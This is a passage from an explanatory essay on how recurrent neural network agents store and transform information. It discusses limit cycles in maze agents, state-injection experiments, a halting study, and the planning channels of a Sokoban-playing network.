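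### What the cycles have to do with the routes

A stable cycle does not necessarily store useful information. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a plain recurrent network learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Its state jittered in a fast, repetitive pattern, which the researchers interpret as a collapse onto a limit cycle. A second network landed better, and its state changed more smoothly and revealed more about the phase of the landing.

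Li and colleagues therefore compared the cycles with the agents' routes. They turned each route into a map of the grid with high values on the route and lower values further away, so that similar routes have similar maps. They represented each cycle by its centre, the average of the network's states along it. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of map values and the weighted sum of network values that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

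With 20,000 cycles in each setting, the correlation stayed above 0.7 for all ten of the first pairs. Similar routes had cycles with nearby centres. In one maze setting with a Mamba network, the distances between routes correlated with the distances between centres at 0.95. In Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for Mamba and 0.75 for a GRU. Changing how the researchers drew the maps made little difference.

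The control used 10,000 artificial cycles made from random states, each adjusted so that an untrained network's output weights would produce the right action. The correlations collapsed after three pairs, so the need to output the right actions cannot explain all ten correlated pairs. But the artificial states did not come from a network receiving observations. A network that only blended its recent observations would also have different averages on different routes, because different routes lead past different walls. Feeding the real observations to an untrained network would be a better control for this.

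The more important test changes the state and watches what the agent does. Li and colleagues did this with the GRU maze agents. An agent that starts with an empty state typically needs about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on its best route. They gave other agents a different state at the start:

| State at the start | Typical steps until the agent settles on its route |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
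| Copied from the cycle of an agent that knows the maze | 50 |
| Copied, but random outside the directions most correlated with the route | 50 |
| Copied, but random in the directions most correlated with the route | 250 |

The copied state contains information the agent would otherwise have to find by exploring. The third and fourth rows show that this information lies in the directions the correlation analysis identified, and that the agent uses it. An untrained network's averages might also correlate with routes, but they would not save an agent 200 steps. In the last row, the agent has lost its knowledge of this maze but does no worse than a beginner. It can still explore, learn and walk, so the change seems to have removed the stored information without damaging the computation that uses it.

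### One cycle for both jobs

These results suggest that the network stores what the agent has learned about the maze by keeping its state on a particular cycle, and that the state's movement around this cycle produces the agent's moves. If so, a single attractor both stores information and transforms it, and the rule that attractors store while transients transform does not describe these agents.

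This is inferred from the results, and Li and colleagues did not test it. The injection test replaces the state only once, before the agent starts to move, so it shows that the state stores the route but not that the loop preserves the route from one episode to the next. The network might hold the route in directions that stay constant during an episode and compute the moves in others, like the networks that kept an item in one direction and the time in another. A plot of the state would still show a loop. The movement must also store something, because the network has to keep track of its place on the route.

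*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) shows how one could examine this more closely. Dräger trained five 128-unit networks to output a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. The average state over each repetition, which is the centre of the cycle, depended mainly on how many repetitions remained. After subtracting this average, the path through the eight symbols was almost the same in every repetition.

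Dräger then used a rule fitted on other sequences to change the state between two repetitions to what it would be with one fewer repetition left. The network stopped one repetition early and got the whole output right in 94.4 percent of new sequences. The rule acts on the complete state, so the result does not prove that the network keeps the count separate from the symbols. Dräger notes that a single countdown of the remaining symbols would also fit. The path round the cycle also differs from sequence to sequence, so the movement both stores and outputs the symbols.

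In a maze, the corresponding experiment would use two routes of equal length. When the agent is halfway along the first, the experimenter would replace the centre of its cycle with the centre of the second route's cycle and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the centre stores the route and the movement around it only reads the route out, the agent should next make the moves that belong halfway along the second route. If the agent gets lost, the centre and the movement are less separate than the inference assumes.

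### Images, larger networks and tasks that do not repeat

In the maze, an analyst could still search for ordinary fixed points under every observation, because there are only 256 observations if each of the eight squares around the agent is either open or blocked. A Procgen image consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost every frame is new, so an analyst can examine only a tiny sample of the frozen-input systems. The whole-episode map avoids this problem by using the images in the order the agent saw them, but each recorded episode then gives a separate map with its own cycles.

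The number of starting states is also small for the size of the state space. Li and colleagues' networks have about 256 to 512 units, and trying only a high and a low value for each of 256 units would take about 10⁷⁷ starts. Contraction makes the problem much easier because many starts lead to the same cycle, but random sampling can still miss a cycle reached from only a small region of that space. The number of cycles found is therefore not a count of the memories a network can hold.

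Tasks without episodes are even harder to analyze. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that repeat and suggest that other agents may rely on fixed points or chaotic attractors. Researchers can still test such an agent for contraction by starting two copies of its network in different states, giving them the same observations, and checking whether their states converge. The result would show how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, but it would not identify a cycle that stores information.

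*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) lists several reports of orbits in much larger models too, specifically language models that apply the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. It is unclear whether this motion contributes to the computation or is only a slowly fading oscillation that delays settling.

### A plan written on the board

Research on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban shows that one can find storage and transformation in a large agent without looking for attractors. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push may make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. On a 10-by-10 board, the network's state consists of 19,200 numbers,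 so a single Jacobian would have almost 370 million entries.

This state is easier to read than a GRU's because it consists of channels, each with one value for every square of the board. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's main output state and found that 59 represent planned movement. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels hold moves for the near future, and others hold later moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over.

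To test whether these channels store the plan, the researchers erased the values the channels carried over from earlier and let the network recompute them from current information. This is an unusually direct test of storage because it removes only what the channels remember. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, to match the number of other channels, still lowered it by 41.3 percent.

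The transformation is visible in the network's kernels, small patterns of weights that it applies identically at every square. Some kernels copy a planned move to the next square in the same direction, so a path grows forward from a box and backward from a target. Weaker kernels add turns. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along a path until the path disappears and another can replace it. Where two short-term plans compete for a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. Increasing the strength of the path-extending kernels by 40 percent helped the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

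This network stores its plan in its activity and the rules for changing that plan in its kernels, so the researchers could interfere with each separately. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks. But the account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear meaning. It also depends on an architecture in which every value corresponds to a position on the board. In a GRU, where any unit can represent a mixture of many things, there may be no channels to interpret.

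The Sokoban agent also moves in loops, but for a different reason from the maze agents. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the plan improved faster during these loops than at comparable times outside them, with planned paths growing by 2.0 squares per step instead of 1.4. When they made the agent wait instead of circle, it then followed the same path as it did after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The circling therefore mainly gives the agent time to plan. Because the network's state does not repeat when the agent returns to its starting position, the agent and its environment together are not on a cycle.

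While the agent waits, it receives the same observation at every step, which provides the constant input needed to search for fixed points. A finished plan might be a fixed point under that input, and the activity that builds the plan might be a transient leading to it. Waiting six steps at the start of a level raised the solve rate by 4.7 percent, but waiting more than 16 steps lowered it slightly from its peak. The network's state may therefore keep changing after the plan is good enough to use.
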